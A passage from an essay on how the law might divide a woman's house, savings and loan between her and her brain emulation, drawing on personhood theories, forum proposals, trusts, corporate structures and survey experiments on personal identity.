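3. Even if frontier AI systems are conscious, they have the wrong kind of consciousness, partly because they are like swarms.
4. Giving AI systems the rights of companies would start a slide towards fuller rights, and humans would lose control.

The first three steps do not exclude Ana's emulation. She has a unified and lasting consciousness if she is faithful to Ana, and her program reproduces the organisation of a human brain, not that of a language model. The argument about swarms would be stronger if the laboratory ran a hundred copies of her for an hour each. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, also says it would be inappropriate to rule out personhood just because a mind runs on silicon.

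The fourth step applies more directly to the emulation. Hoel warns that AI systems with a right to vote would quickly outnumber human voters, because people can clone them. The same is true of emulations. But a legislature could restrict copying, or votes for copies, and still protect the emulation's life and let her own a bank account. Hoel wants the powers that come with rights to stay, at least for now, with conscious human beings and their organisations. Whether that includes the emulation depends on whether someone with a human mind but no human body counts as a human being.

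One of Hoel and Aguirre's remedies, described in Hoel's *Introducing: Qualiaphobic AI* (2026), is to build neural networks that no theory of consciousness would predict to be conscious. A company could try this with a chatbot, but not with Ana's emulation. Functionalists think that reproducing the organisation of Ana's brain is enough for consciousness, so no faithful emulation could meet this condition, and the company could follow the advice only by never running one.

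Some legislatures have gone further than Hoel. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* describes laws in Idaho (2022) and Utah (2024) that deny personhood to AI. The legislative record suggests that the laws' supporters wanted only members of *Homo sapiens* to qualify. If the emulation were running in Idaho, a court would first have to decide whether a model of a human brain is an artificial intelligence.

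### Rights and duties in a bundle

*Legal Personhood*, by Kurki, gives the common definition of legal persons as beings that have rights or duties under a legal system, or at least can have rights. Human rights law makes every born human being a legal person, which doesn't help an emulation who was never born. But the common definition doesn't mention birth, and companies satisfy it.

In *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, Martin turns this idea into a test meant to cover uploaded humans as well as AI systems. Each kind of legal person has its own bundle of rights and duties. To have a right, a being must be able to understand it and exercise it voluntarily. Martin takes these conditions from an American case about a comatose patient, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that someone who cannot make an informed choice cannot exercise a right to refuse treatment. Rights often come with duties, so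 anyone who may sue must also obey the court when sued. Infants are an exception, because they have rights before they can have duties.

The emulation passes the tests of understanding and choice as easily as the original does. What Martin calls the "enforcement gap" is a bigger obstacle. A court can fine or imprison a human being who ignores her duties, but a digital mind might escape the consequences, for instance by leaving a copy of herself on a server abroad. A legislature might reasonably require the emulation to register where she runs before it lets her sign contracts. That would be a condition on using some rights, and it would not justify deleting her. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too* distinguishes "thin" personhood, which mainly covers owning, contracting and suing, from the "thick" kind that includes political rights, so the law does not have to grant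 or refuse every right at once.

The bundle also includes debts. If the emulation is a new person, she never borrowed the 80,000, and the lender cannot ask her to repay it. Being a new person still leaves her worse off, because Ana owned much more than she owed. But if Ana had owed 500,000 more than she owned, the emulation would be better off as a new person, and the original might be the one arguing in court that they were both Ana.

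## Ways to divide or share property and debts

If the emulation has a claim to some of what Ana owned, and not only a claim against whoever made her, a court needs a rule for dividing a house, a bank account and a loan. No legal system has one yet. Friedman, a law professor, points out in *Does Technology Require New Law?* (2001) that the law assumes each person has a "well-defined identity", and asks which version of an uploaded person would own the property and answer for the crimes. In Cato Unbound's *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (2018), he raised much the same questions about property and contracts as Sandberg did in Live Science, and also left them open.

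Most of the proposed answers come from mailing lists, web forums and science fiction, though some contributors, such as Sandberg, also study the subject professionally. Nearly all adapt an existing legal arrangement. American copyright law came to cover computer programs in much the same way. According to Friedman, a program burned into a chip is hardly a "writing", but some courts, and eventually Congress, in effect read the word as "writings or computer programs". A legislature could likewise stretch the rules for co-owners, spouses or companies to cover copies.

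### 160,000 each

The simplest scheme gives each woman half. In the mailing-list post *Re: Uploading*, Sandberg (1997) suggested that when people copy themselves, the copies should divide the possessions "equitably". His 2001 list of legal systems for a fictional setting includes one in which both copies are separate legal persons with equal rights to the property.

Ana has a house worth 300,000, savings of 100,000 and a loan of 80,000, so her net worth is 320,000 and an equal split gives each woman 160,000. They could sell the house, pay off the loan and split the remaining money. If the original wants to stay in the house, she can keep it along with the loan, let the emulation have the savings, and pay her another 60,000. The original then has 300,000 − 80,000 − 60,000 = 160,000, and the emulation has 100,000 + 60,000 = 160,000. But the original must borrow the 60,000, which raises her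 debt from 80,000 before the scan to 140,000.

In *copying and subjective experience*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, one contributor favours an equal split because it avoids arguments about who the original is. In Ana's case everybody knows who the original is and the argument is about whether that matters, but an equal split avoids that argument too. Another contributor compares the problem to a death without a will. The law then supplies a default, which has varied a great deal between societies. Some gave everything to the eldest son, and others divided it among all the sons or let daughters share. Equal division may be a sensible default for copies, but the history of inheritance suggests that not everyone will find it obvious.

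The main objection, raised in the same thread, is that a person would lose half her possessions every time she duplicated herself. Some forum writers see this as an advantage because it would make people think hard before copying themselves. That reply is fair if Ana orders the emulation herself, but it fails if a thief runs her scan, because she didn't choose to be copied.

### Joint ownership until the two part

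Daniel Eliot Boese, who writes online as DataPacRat, suggests that making a copy of a person should automatically create a contract between the two, under which both at first own everything the one person had. He models this on marriage in *Contract and identity law updated for forks*, a thread on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase. When two people marry, some of their property and responsibilities become joint, and if they sign no contract, local law supplies standard terms, including terms for ending the marriage.

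On the day of the scan, then, the two women own the whole 320,000 together, and neither has a separate 160,000 until one of them asks to leave. This arrangement fits Lewis's view that two people bought the house, but it doesn't depend on it, because the law can make people co-owners of things that only one of them bought.

A LessWrong contributor describes a joint account in the contributor's own marriage. Neither spouse owns a particular part of the money, and either may spend all of it. Martine Rothblatt, a lawyer and entrepreneur, also makes this comparison in her blog post *What Are Mindclones?* (2009), using "mindclone" to mean a software version of someone's mind. She says that having a joint account doesn't stop most people from marrying, and that we will know our mindclones far better than the people we marry.

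Knowing each other well may be little comfort to an original and an emulation who share a bank account. If the original would be tempted to empty the account before the emulation could, she can be fairly sure that the emulation is tempted too. Unlike a spouse, the emulation also didn't choose her partner, and she woke up already sharing the account. The bank could reduce the risk by requiring both signatures for any payment above, say, 5,000.

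Ana and her emulation would also have to choose a form of co-ownership. Under joint tenancy, one form in English and American law, the survivor takes the whole property when the other owner dies. An emulation may not age, so she would probably outlive Ana and own the whole house, which she could not live in, and Ana's child would inherit none of it. Tenancy in common, the other main form, seems much safer for Ana's family because each owner can leave her share to anyone.

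### Divorce without a marriage

Joint owners need a way to stop sharing property, and one contributor to the LessWrong thread suggests a process modelled on divorce. Two copies could file for legal separation and divide their assets themselves or with the help of a court or arbitrator. Another contributor objects that spouses can stop being spouses, but copies remain copies for as long as both exist. The reply is that their legal relationship can end even if they remain copies. This seems right, since former business partners can stop sharing a bank account even though they will always have founded the same firm.

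In the journal article *The Legal Status of Multiple Revived Versions of a Person*, Rothblatt (2012) expects most versions of a person to stay together under a single legal identity. A version who wanted to leave would apply for a separate identity, and psychologists would certify that the version had become different enough to count as a new person. Rothblatt compares this to "no fault" divorce.

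The psychological test would work poorly in Ana's dispute. An emulation who wants to leave on her first afternoon would fail it because she has hardly changed. Yet the two women may be quarrelling over the house because they are still so alike. A court would serve them better by letting either of them leave on request.

Divorce courts in many places consider each spouse's contributions, needs and earning capacity. The two Anas made the same contribution before the scan, so a judge would have to look at their needs and at what happened afterwards. Suppose they share everything for a year, during which the original saves 20,000 from her job and the emulation spends 10,000 of the joint savings on computing power, leaving 330,000 to divide. If the judge treats it all as common property, each gets 165,000. If the judge divides only the 320,000 Ana had on the day of the scan, and leaves each woman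 with her own later gains and costs, the original gets 180,000 and the emulation 150,000.

Dividing property by need could produce a less equal result. A judge might leave the original with the house and the loan, worth a net 220,000, and give the emulation the 100,000 in savings. If running the emulation costs 10,000 a year, the savings would last ten years. She could reasonably object that she would still need money to keep running after that.

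### Terms set before the scan

Many people who have discussed copying advise settling the terms beforehand. In DataPacRat's thread, Sandberg, posting as Arenamontanus, imagines a society that runs entirely on contracts. Before copying themselves, its members sign a statement of which possessions go to which copy. The statement might provide for an even split, a more complicated one, or a company that both copies own. Anyone who forgets to sign one risks lawsuits. Outsiders also set their own terms for copying. A security firm, for example, might continue its contract with one copy and promise the other an identical contract at the usual price.

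In December 2019 a blogger wrote a letter of this kind to any future clone who might wake up with the same memories. Under its terms, neither will kill the other. The newcomer must take a new name, find a new job and get new identity documents, and in return the older one will help the newcomer into the relationships they both remember. The letter doesn't mention money. The blogger reasoned that this was the best time to make a deal because only one person had to agree to it.

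Suppose Ana signs an agreement the night before her scan. It leaves the house and savings to the original, and gives the emulation 60,000 and responsibility for half of the loan. This agreement may not bind the emulation. *Copying and subjective experience* points out that an agreement made before duplication binds both copies only if the law recognises both as the person who signed it.

The original therefore has the same problem as the scanning company with its waiver. She can hold the emulation to the agreement only by conceding that the emulation is Ana too, and then she has no other defence if the court finds the terms invalid. A more technical difficulty is that a contract needs at least two parties, and unless Lewis is right, Ana was only one person when she signed.

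Ana could avoid most of this by using a trust instead of a contract. The night before the scan, she would transfer the house and savings to a trustee, who must use them for the benefit of both women on the terms she has written. Beneficiaries do not have to sign anything, and people already set up trusts for grandchildren not yet born. So the trust works whether the emulation is Ana or a new person. It works even if neither woman is Ana, since a trust can outlast the person who made it.

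A trust can give the emulation money, but it can't make a new person owe anything. At most, Ana can attach a condition to the gift. She could offer the emulation assets worth 200,000, half the combined value of the house and savings, on the condition that the emulation takes over 40,000 of the loan. The emulation could accept and have a net 160,000, or refuse the whole offer and start with nothing.

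Boese's *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* (2015), a fictional document dated 2040, imagines an agreement that hardly needs a court to enforce it. LoadBear is an emulated man who lets anybody download and run him on fixed conditions, which include contact with the outside world and a ban on torture. Each new copy keeps the agreement because his survival depends on it. Strangers will go on running LoadBears only if LoadBears have a record of keeping their word. This is plausible for someone with 2,387 running copies, all looking for work. Ana's emulation will divide a house with the original only once, so her reputation gives her much less reason to accept bad terms.

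### Changing her mind afterwards

Even a valid agreement may seem outrageous to the person who loses by it. The LessWrong thread describes someone who feels sure of waking up as the original, and so agrees beforehand that the original should keep everything. The copy wakes up, realises it is the copy, and decides that equal shares would be fairer. The original is unmoved, assuming that any copy would say so. The original could also lose out. If Ana thought of the emulation as her real future and agreed that the emulation should get nearly everything, the original might find after the procedure that she had signed away her house.

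Perhaps it is fair to hold both women to the terms because Ana chose them before she knew which one she would be. Rawls similarly argued that principles of justice are fair if people would choose them from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they would have.

Suppose Ana believes she has an even chance of waking up as the original or the emulation. If the original gets 320,000 and the emulation gets nothing, Ana's expected share is 160,000. An equal split also gives her 160,000, so the expected sums alone give her no reason to share. She has a reason if extra money is worth less to her the more she has. For example, suppose the value of a sum is its square root. An equal split is then worth √160,000 = 400 to her, whichever woman she turns out to be. The unequal split is worth √320,000, about 566, if she is the original and nothing if she is the emulation.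 That averages 283, so she should choose the equal split.

The weakness in this argument is its assumption that Ana has an even chance of being either woman. Rawls's choosers do not know who they will be, but many people would enter a scanner certain that they would walk out again, and so would have no selfish reason to leave the emulation anything. It is also unclear whether "the probability of waking up as the copy" means anything, since both women will wake up. The LessWrong contributors argue about this at length without settling it. Choosing in advance therefore makes the terms fair only if Ana took both women's futures equally seriously, and a court could not tell from her signature whether she did.

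Participants in another forum discussion suggested enforcing such agreements only if a coin toss after the copying decides who gets which role. Ana cannot toss a coin for her body, but she could describe two shares and let a coin assign them. However, the coin might give the emulation the bedroom, which the original needs. It seems better to divide the property as two people divide a cake, where one cuts and the other chooses. Ana writes down two shares that she considers equally good, and the emulation chooses between them. For example, one share could be the house with 140,000 of debt, and the other could be 160,000 in cash. Ana then has no reason to make one share worse, even if she is certain that she will be the original.

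If the terms were ambiguous, a court might be able to ask an earlier copy of Ana what she had meant. *Rules*, the chapter on law in the economist Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, suggests that courts in a society of emulations could use archived copies of a mind from just before an event to find out what the person had intended. The laboratory still has Ana's scan, but running it again would create a third woman who remembered buying the house. If shares were equal, each woman's would fall to about 106,667, and the new witness would have as much reason as the other two to remember the terms in her own favour. Switching her off after she testified would save money, but she would have the same claim as the first emulation not to be deleted.

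### When the emulation makes eight more

Any scheme that divides property and debts by the number of claimants is vulnerable to further copying. If the emulation makes eight copies of herself before anyone divides the estate, there will be nine emulations and one original.

If the court divides the estate per head, each of the ten gets 32,000, the same share as when a thief ran nine copies of Ana. The nine emulations together get 288,000, or nine tenths of the total. If the court divides it by branch, the original gets half, and the first emulation and her copies split the other half. The original then keeps 160,000, and each of the nine emulations gets about 17,800. DataPacRat proposed the branching method for votes, but the same arithmetic works for money and for the 80,000 loan.

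| | Two claimants | Ten, per head | Ten, by branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original's net share | 160,000 | 32,000 | 160,000 |
| Each emulation's net share | 160,000 | 32,000 | 17,778 |
| All emulations together | 160,000 | 288,000 | 160,000 |
| Original's part of the loan | 40,000 | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Each emulation's part of the loan | 40,000 | 8,000 | 4,444 |

Under the per-head rule, the first emulation ends up with 32,000 instead of 160,000. She benefits from the copies only if she regards their money as her own or can get them to hand it over. An emulation who believes in branching identity may well regard their money as hers. The original could then retaliate by having eight emulations made for her side. With eighteen claimants, each side would again have 160,000, and each individual would have 17,778.

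Branching is the better rule because the copies' shares come out of the share of whoever decides to make them. But it needs an accurate family tree, and the emulation may be able to choose its shape. Boese's fictional LoadBears number themselves by descent. In his system the first emulation would be Ana.1. If she copies herself as she is now, the copies are Ana.1.1 to Ana.1.8 and share her half. If she persuades the laboratory to run the original scan eight more times, the new emulations are Ana.2 to Ana.9. Each descends directly from pre-scan Ana, so there are ten branches and the original's share is back to 32,000.

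A court could close this loophole by treating the scan file as one branch, however often anyone runs it. But if a thief then ran the file eight times, the first emulation would bear the entire loss, despite being as innocent as the original. A fairer rule would give unauthorised copies no share of Ana's estate and let them claim support from whoever made them. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them.

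Boese also imagined the records that a branching rule would need. His *Dividual Interaction Protocols*, written for Orion's Arm, the same fictional setting as Sandberg's list, describes an "identity log" for each digital mind. The log records when the mind starts, pauses, is edited or splits, and it can refer to the logs of related minds. Anyone can then apply their preferred theory of identity to the same facts. The protocols include sample rules for legal responsibility, but most jurisdictions in the story ignore them in favour of their own. This is realistic, because a log could show that the emulation made eight copies at noon on Tuesday, but not whether those copies should share in the house. People who steal emulations are also unlikely to keep logs.

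The surest protection is to divide the estate early. Once the original and the emulation each own 160,000 outright, copies made later can divide only their maker's share. Some claimants might still turn up late, for instance if a laboratory had secretly started an emulation before the division. Friedman cites a similar problem in a Mississippi case about a man who disappeared in 1969, was legally dead from 1976, and came back in 1983 to reclaim property that his wife had inherited and sold. A legislature might give late claimants a year or two to come forward and then let everyone else keep what they had.

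### What the lender can collect

Before the scan, the lender had one borrower, who had assets worth 400,000 and owed 80,000. If a court divides the loan in two, the lender has to collect 40,000 from each woman. The emulation might spend her money on hardware and move to a server abroad, and the lender would lose half the loan because of a scan it never agreed to.

One remedy is for the women to pay off the loan before dividing anything. That would use 80,000 of the 100,000 in savings, so if the original kept the house, the emulation would take the remaining 20,000 and the original would owe her 140,000. The original would owe the same total as when she kept the loan and owed the emulation 60,000, but the emulation would now bear the risk that the original does not pay.

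The other remedy is joint and several liability. The lender may demand the full 80,000 from either woman, and the one who pays may recover 40,000 from the other. DataPacRat takes this approach to compensation for crimes committed before copying. As long as the victim gets the full amount, it does not matter which copy pays. Under this rule, the original bears the risk that the emulation disappears, instead of the lender. This seems fair if Ana ordered the scan, but not if someone stole it.

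People disagree about who should pay when a debtor's mind and body are separated. *Do Obligations Follow the Mind or Body?* (Protzko, Tobia and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 300 Americans read a story where Jane incurs a $2,000 obligation and surgeons then swap her brain with Anne's. Of the 257 who thought somebody still had to pay, half took all the money from the account belonging to Jane's body, 21% took it from the account belonging to her mind, and the rest split it. Lawyers, accountants and bankers leaned further towards the body. People who follow the body would send Ana's bill to the original, while those who follow the mind could send it to the original, the emulation or both.

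Creditors also need protection from agreements between the copies. Ana could sign terms that gave the original the house and the emulation the 80,000 loan. If the emulation had no money, the lender couldn't collect it. Courts can already undo transfers that debtors make to cheat their creditors, and they could undo this one too.

Copying might also tempt people who owe more than they own. If Ana owed 500,000 more than she owned, and ten copies divided the debt equally, each would owe only 50,000. Another post in the *Re: Uploading* thread applies the same division to a prison sentence. A killer who expects to serve eight years makes ten duplicates, the original goes into hiding, and each duplicate serves 9.6 months. Joint and several liability prevents this with debts, because each copy owes the full 500,000 until somebody pays it. But it also lets someone in Ana's position create a conscious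 being who is bankrupt from her first moment, which is hard to defend if she had no say in it.

Inheritance law offers a compromise. Heirs generally do not have to pay a dead relative's debts from their own money, though creditors can take what they are owed from the estate before the heirs inherit. Under a similar rule, the emulation would be liable for Ana's old debts only up to the value of what she received from Ana. She could lose her share, but the lender could not take her future wages. *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment* deals with a separate debt, which a copy runs up by using somebody's computer. Its terms forbid unreasonable debts of this kind and require that the copy either have a realistic chance of paying or go free.

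Debts taken on after the scan are easier to assign, unless the women share their property. If the original borrows 30,000 for a car the following week, the emulation doesn't owe any of it. DataPacRat compares a copy to a wife whose husband breaks the law. She doesn't go to prison, but his fine may come out of their shared property.

### One legal person for both

The most ambitious scheme gives the two women a single legal personality that owns everything and is responsible for both. Sandberg's 2001 list contains two versions. In one, copying creates a kind of corporation. Both copies have an equal say in it and can dissolve it by ordinary legal means. In the other, only the collective, which he calls a "dividual", has rights. It owns the property, and if one copy robs a bank, the whole dividual goes to court. Illegally erasing a copy counts only as vandalism, because the collective survives.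 A share in a house is not a strong enough reason for a conscious emulation to accept that.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a comparable entity for AI systems, the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. The paper proposes it because AI agents can copy, split and merge so easily that nobody can tell which of them caused a given harm. A victim could sue the A-corp without first working out which copy was responsible. The A-corp could also own property and make contracts. Humans would own it and AI systems would run it. It would act only through a secure digital certificate, and whoever held the certificate could give others limited permissions.

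The main advantage in Ana's case is that nobody has to decide who Ana is, because a company called Ana Ltd could own the house and owe the loan. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that a fictional legal person need not be strictly identical with the system behind it, so the law can avoid puzzles about copies. But Arbel and colleagues require human owners. If a court did not count the emulation as human, the original would own the company and the emulation would only work for it. An ordinary company with 100 shares, 50 for each woman, would be fairer. It would also limit the effects of copying, because if the emulation made eight copies of herself, the nine would still have 50 shares between them.

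The main disadvantage is that each woman pays for the other's mistakes. Suppose the emulation carelessly causes an accident while doing business for Ana Ltd, and a court awards the victim 200,000. The company's net worth falls from 320,000 to 120,000, so each woman's half falls from 160,000 to 60,000. The original loses 100,000 over an accident she had nothing to do with. If the women had divided the property first, the emulation would have paid her entire 160,000, the victim would have been 40,000 short, and the original would have lost nothing. Similarly, if the emulation borrows 50,000 in the company's name for hardware that soon becomes worthless, each woman's half falls by 25,000.

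Sharing is therefore good for creditors and victims but risky for the two women. Arbel and colleagues expect the risk to improve behaviour. They argue that AI systems running an A-corp will share control only with others that have the same goals, because any mistake could lose them the resources they need, and that badly run A-corps will go out of business. The two Anas start with nearly the same goals, but no such process keeps them aligned afterwards. The failure of badly run companies also does little to help the original if hers is one of them. Limited permissions would help more, such as letting each woman spend 5,000 a month alone and requiring the other's consent for anything above that.

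*What If the Mindware Is Buggy* (2010), another post on Rothblatt's blog, sets strict conditions for sharing an identity. The original must swear that the mindclone has shown the same personality, memories and values for at least a year, and must accept that any reward or penalty for the mindclone also falls on her. The government must approve the software and the data, and may want psychologists to spend about an hour a week with the pair for a year. These precautions make sense given what the original is taking on. But they give the original a veto, and they leave the emulation without a share for the first year, when she may need it most. In the meantime, Rothblatt would make whoever created the emulation responsible for her, as a parent is for a child.

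Rothblatt's rule for a mindclone who later malfunctions and diverges is much worse. Under this rule, the original may have the mindclone painlessly terminated in the worst cases, and this is not murder because the mindclone is legally part of the original. Rothblatt says that the mindclone may do to the original whatever the original may do to herself. If that includes ending her life, either woman could win a dispute over 320,000 by killing the other first. No arrangement for sharing property should take away either woman's separate right to life.

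Short of that, several events could end the arrangement. One of the women could ask to leave, and a court would divide the assets. They could also deadlock, since each owns 50 shares and neither can outvote the other. Courts in many countries can wind up a deadlocked company. The company could also go bankrupt. DataPacRat also mentions that the copies might merge back into one individual, who would inherit everything, though nobody knows how to merge two minds, least of all when one is in a living brain.

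The company would have to settle everything it owed up to the day of a separation before either woman took her half. If leaving cancelled a woman's share of the debts, the original could leave the day after the emulation's accident, take her 160,000 and let the victim collect what he could from the rest. Boese's fictional emulation clans, which pay the debts of every copy of a member, work hard to prevent unauthorised copying. LoadBear, whose file anyone can download, refuses to pay for copies that other people make. Ana should probably refuse to pay for such copies too, unless she knows exactly who has her scan.

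## Whether being the original should count: test cases and experiments

Most schemes for dividing Ana's property treat the two women alike once a court accepts that the emulation has a claim. The original may still feel that she should get more because she is the original. In the basic case it is hard to say what that amounts to, because she has the old body, an unbroken life and a complete memory all at once. Four changes to the case pull these apart:

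1. The two women wake in identical rooms. The emulation's virtual body looks and feels like Ana's, so neither woman can tell which one she is.
2. The laboratory stores the scan and first runs the emulation ten years later.
3. The scan misses some of Ana's memories, including her memory of buying the house.
4. A year after the scan, the original has a stroke and forgets much of her earlier life. The emulation still remembers it.

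| | Only the same organism is Ana | The closest continuer is Ana | Both women continue Ana equally | Relation R matters, not identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can tell | The original owns everything without knowing that she does | The original, if the body counts at all | Equal standing | Nearly equal links to Ana |
| Ten-year delay | The original | The original, unless ordinary change makes her less close | Equal standing in what Ana had at the scan | The emulation may have the stronger link |
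| Emulation lacks memories | The original | The original, even if the body counts for nothing | Equal standing, until too much is missing | The emulation has the weaker link |
| Original loses memories | The original | The emulation, if the loss is large enough | Equal standing | The emulation has the stronger link |
| Verdict its holders may find hard to accept | The emulation gets nothing even when she alone remembers Ana's life | A stroke or a faulty scan can decide who Ana is | Someone who woke this morning can claim half of a ten-year-old estate | If links set the shares, illness shrinks the sick woman's share |

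### Two identical rooms

The laboratory staff know which woman is the biological original, so a court that accepted animalism could easily identify the owner. The women themselves don't know until a technician opens the door. If only the original has a claim, each should think until then that she has an even chance of owning 320,000 or nothing, and the emulation then loses an expected 160,000 when she learns that her mind runs on a computer.

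The original's advocates can reply that ignorance does not change who owns what. If two diners leave identical umbrellas in a stand, each still owns only one, even if nobody can tell which is whose. That seems right, so the case does not refute the original's claim. Like Wiley's headset example, it only undermines the argument that the original can tell from the inside that she is Ana.

The case is harder if the laboratory builds a second living body so similar to the first that no test can identify the original, and then loses its records. A civil claimant usually has to show that her claim is more likely true than not, and neither woman could do that. Even an animalist judge, who would believe that only one of the women had bought the house, might then divide it equally between them.

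### Ten years in storage

Suppose Ana's emulation is first run ten years after the scan and thinks the scan was that morning. Meanwhile, the original has raised her net worth from 320,000 to 500,000. Defenders of branching can compare the emulation to a woman who wakes from a ten-year coma and still owns her house. The emulation's equal standing covers only what Ana had when the two lives separated, so the emulation could claim half of the 320,000, or 160,000, and the original would keep 340,000. If the original had only 100,000 left, she would owe the emulation more than she had.

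The comparison with a coma is weak because nobody else lives as the patient while she is unconscious. The original has spent ten years saving and planning as the sole owner, perhaps without knowing that the laboratory still had the file. That is a good reason to limit a late claim, regardless of who is Ana, but it gives the original no advantage in the basic case, where the emulation starts the same afternoon.

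Ten years would change the original too. On the closest continuer theory, that could cost her her identity. Let b be the weight of the body and p the fraction of Ana's psychology that the original still has. The original scores (1 − b)p + b, and a fresh, perfect emulation scores 1 − b. The original is closer only if

p > (1 − 2b)/(1 − b).

If the body counts for a fifth, p has to be more than 0.75 for the original to remain Ana, so an original who had kept 70% of her outlook and memories would stop being Ana when somebody started the file. Nozick can avoid this by saying that beliefs which grew out of Ana's continue her just as well as unchanged ones do. This fits his idea of a continuer, but it helps less when a stroke destroys memories.

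### Who has forgotten what

If the stroke leaves the original with less than three quarters of Ana's psychology, the emulation is Ana under the same formula, at least when we compare the two women as they are now. Relation R also links the emulation more closely than the original to the woman who bought the house. A court that followed either measure would take the house from the original just after she had become seriously ill.

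Ordinary stroke patients keep their houses, and if they cannot manage their affairs, a court can appoint someone to do it for them. The emulation would be unusually well qualified for that role because she remembers what Ana wanted, though she would also have a motive to decide in her own favour. Her memories seem a better reason to consult her about the original's half than to give it to her.

If the emulation is missing memories instead, Nozick's theory gives a strange result. With no weight on the body, a perfect scan produces a tie and neither woman is Ana, but a slightly faulty scan breaks the tie in the original's favor, so Ana survives only because of the error. Larger faults are a problem for branching, because if a continuation needs at least half of a person's psychology, a drop from 51% to 49% of Ana's takes an emulation from equal standing with the original to none.

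An emulation who has forgotten the purchase can point out that people with amnesia keep what they bought. But they may keep it because the same organism is still alive, as the original will argue, or because the rest of their psychology continues, as the emulation will argue.

Experiments on imagined brain transplants suggest that many people don't treat memory as essential. In *The moral self and moral duties*, participants judged which of two patients was their real partner after the partner and a stranger swapped brains. With no other change, 76% chose the patient with the partner's brain. If the partner had also lost their memories, 63% still chose that patient and 32% chose neither. Losing their moral conscience made a bigger difference, with 51% choosing that patient and 40% choosing neither. These results support the claim of an original who has had a stroke more than that of an emulation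 with gaps in her memory, because the emulation has no part of Ana's brain.

Debts seem even less sensitive to psychological change. Protzko and colleagues told 289 Americans about a patient who had taken out a $10,000 loan before surgeons replaced damaged parts of the patient's brain. In one version the patient forgot how to swim, and in the other lost all moral conscience. Participants thought losing a conscience changed the person much more than forgetting how to swim. But 87% overall said the patient still had to repay the loan, and the kind of loss made no significant difference to their answers.

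### Dividing $100,000

None of those patients had to share anything with a second successor. Woike and colleagues asked people to imagine that an accident in hyperspace was about to turn them into two people, A and B. Each of five traits would go to either A or B: body and appearance, personality and psychology, memory and knowledge, friends, and possessions. Each successor's remaining traits would come from a random person of the participant's age and gender. Each participant saw one of the 2⁵ = 32 possible distributions.

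In Study 1, 704 Americans divided $100,000 of insurance money between A and B before the split. The most common choice was to divide it equally. On average, participants gave more to the successor with their memory and to the one with their psychology. Which successor had their body, friends or possessions made no significant difference. When memory and psychology went to different successors, more than half of the participants divided the money roughly equally. The divisions were less equal when one successor had both.

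Some participants divided the money equally because they felt equally close to both successors, and others because they thought it was fair to treat two people alike. Another 87 participants, contrary to the instructions, used their allocations to make up for what a successor had lost. An equal split is therefore weak evidence that someone identified with both successors, though it may be evidence about what people think is fair.

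Study 2 ruled out sharing. Another 821 Americans chose either A or B to inherit an estate that nobody could divide or sell. Woike and colleagues then estimated how much each trait affected the choice:

| Trait | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Memory and knowledge | 9.52 |
| Personality and psychology | 3.73 |
| Body and appearance | 1.58 |
| Friends | 1.45 |
| Possessions | 1.18 (not significant) |

Moving the memories from A to B multiplied the odds of choosing B by 9.52 if the other traits stayed where they were. The odds ratios for the other four traits multiply to about 10. In the model, a successor with only the participant's memories was therefore about as likely to inherit as one with everything else.

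Holding the participant's belongings gave a successor no significant advantage in either study. This result is relevant to the argument that the original should keep the house because she already lives there. However, participants were allocating new money, and nobody asked them to take belongings away from anyone.

The studies also differ from Ana's case in two ways. First, neither successor was a surviving original, because the accident ended the participant's present existence and produced both successors at once. Second, each trait went to only one successor, so no participant compared two people who both had the same full set of memories. The large effect of memory therefore shows why people might prefer the emulation to a stranger with Ana's face, but not whether they would prefer the emulation to the original, who remembers just as much.

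### One man on two planets

Some participants accepted that they would be both successors, which the logic of numerical identity forbids. Woike and colleagues describe these participants as "not most, but still numerous". In Study 2, agreement with "You are two people after the incident" averaged 2.19, compared with 3.42 for having survived and 1.73 for no longer existing. In Study 1, people agreed more with being two people when their memory and psychology had gone to different successors.

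Weaver and Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018) asked about this more directly. In their first story, a machine on Earth scans a man called Derek and rebuilds him on both Venus and Mars. One man hugs Derek's wife and the other hugs his mother. Of the people who read this story, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, but only 56% ticked both planets when asked where he was. In another story, surgeons put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, and the corresponding figures were 73% and 51%.

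Large majorities gave similar answers when the two men spent a week apart, and when one gained five pounds while the other lost five. But at the end of those later stories, both men step back into the machines and a single man comes out on Earth, holding the shirt one had fetched and the trousers the other had fetched. Readers may have counted one Derek throughout because there was one at the end. The first two stories do not have this problem, so they are better evidence about the two Anas, who will not merge.

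People make similar judgments about things other than persons. Weaver and Turri describe a 2006 experiment in which Lance Rips and two colleagues asked adults to imagine a machine that made two duplicates of an animal and destroyed the original's matter. Many participants said both duplicates were the original. In 2011 Rips found much the same for an iceberg that splits in two. *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?* (De Freitas and Rips, 2024) reports that as many as half of the participants said both pieces were the original iceberg.

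It is unclear what participants mean by such answers. *One—But Not the Same* points out that a story can call an old man "he" throughout and still leave open whether he is "the same person" he was as a boy. The pronoun already treats him as numerically one man, so "the same person" must sometimes mean something other than numerical identity. Someone who says that Derek is on both planets might likewise mean that each man is just like Derek. These results give some support to branching as a way people naturally talk, but less to the idea that two women can each hold all of one person's rights. No original stayed behind in any of the stories.

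### When the original is still there

De Freitas and Rips tested a case in which the original survives. Participants imagined that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain and placed it in front of them. In the simplest version, the scientists woke the copy and left the original alive. When asked who was "you" at the end, 87% of participants chose the original and the other 13% chose both.

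The study of heirs might have led us to expect a much closer result. Both candidates have the memory and psychology, so suppose these cancel out and only the body is left. Moving the body from one side to the other multiplied the odds by 1.58, so adding it to one side of a tie should multiply them by about √1.58 = 1.26, giving the original only a 56% chance of winning. This calculation goes beyond what either study tested, since one was about identity and the other about an inheritance. Still, the gap between 56% and 87% suggests that having stayed alive counts for much more than a list of traits would predict.

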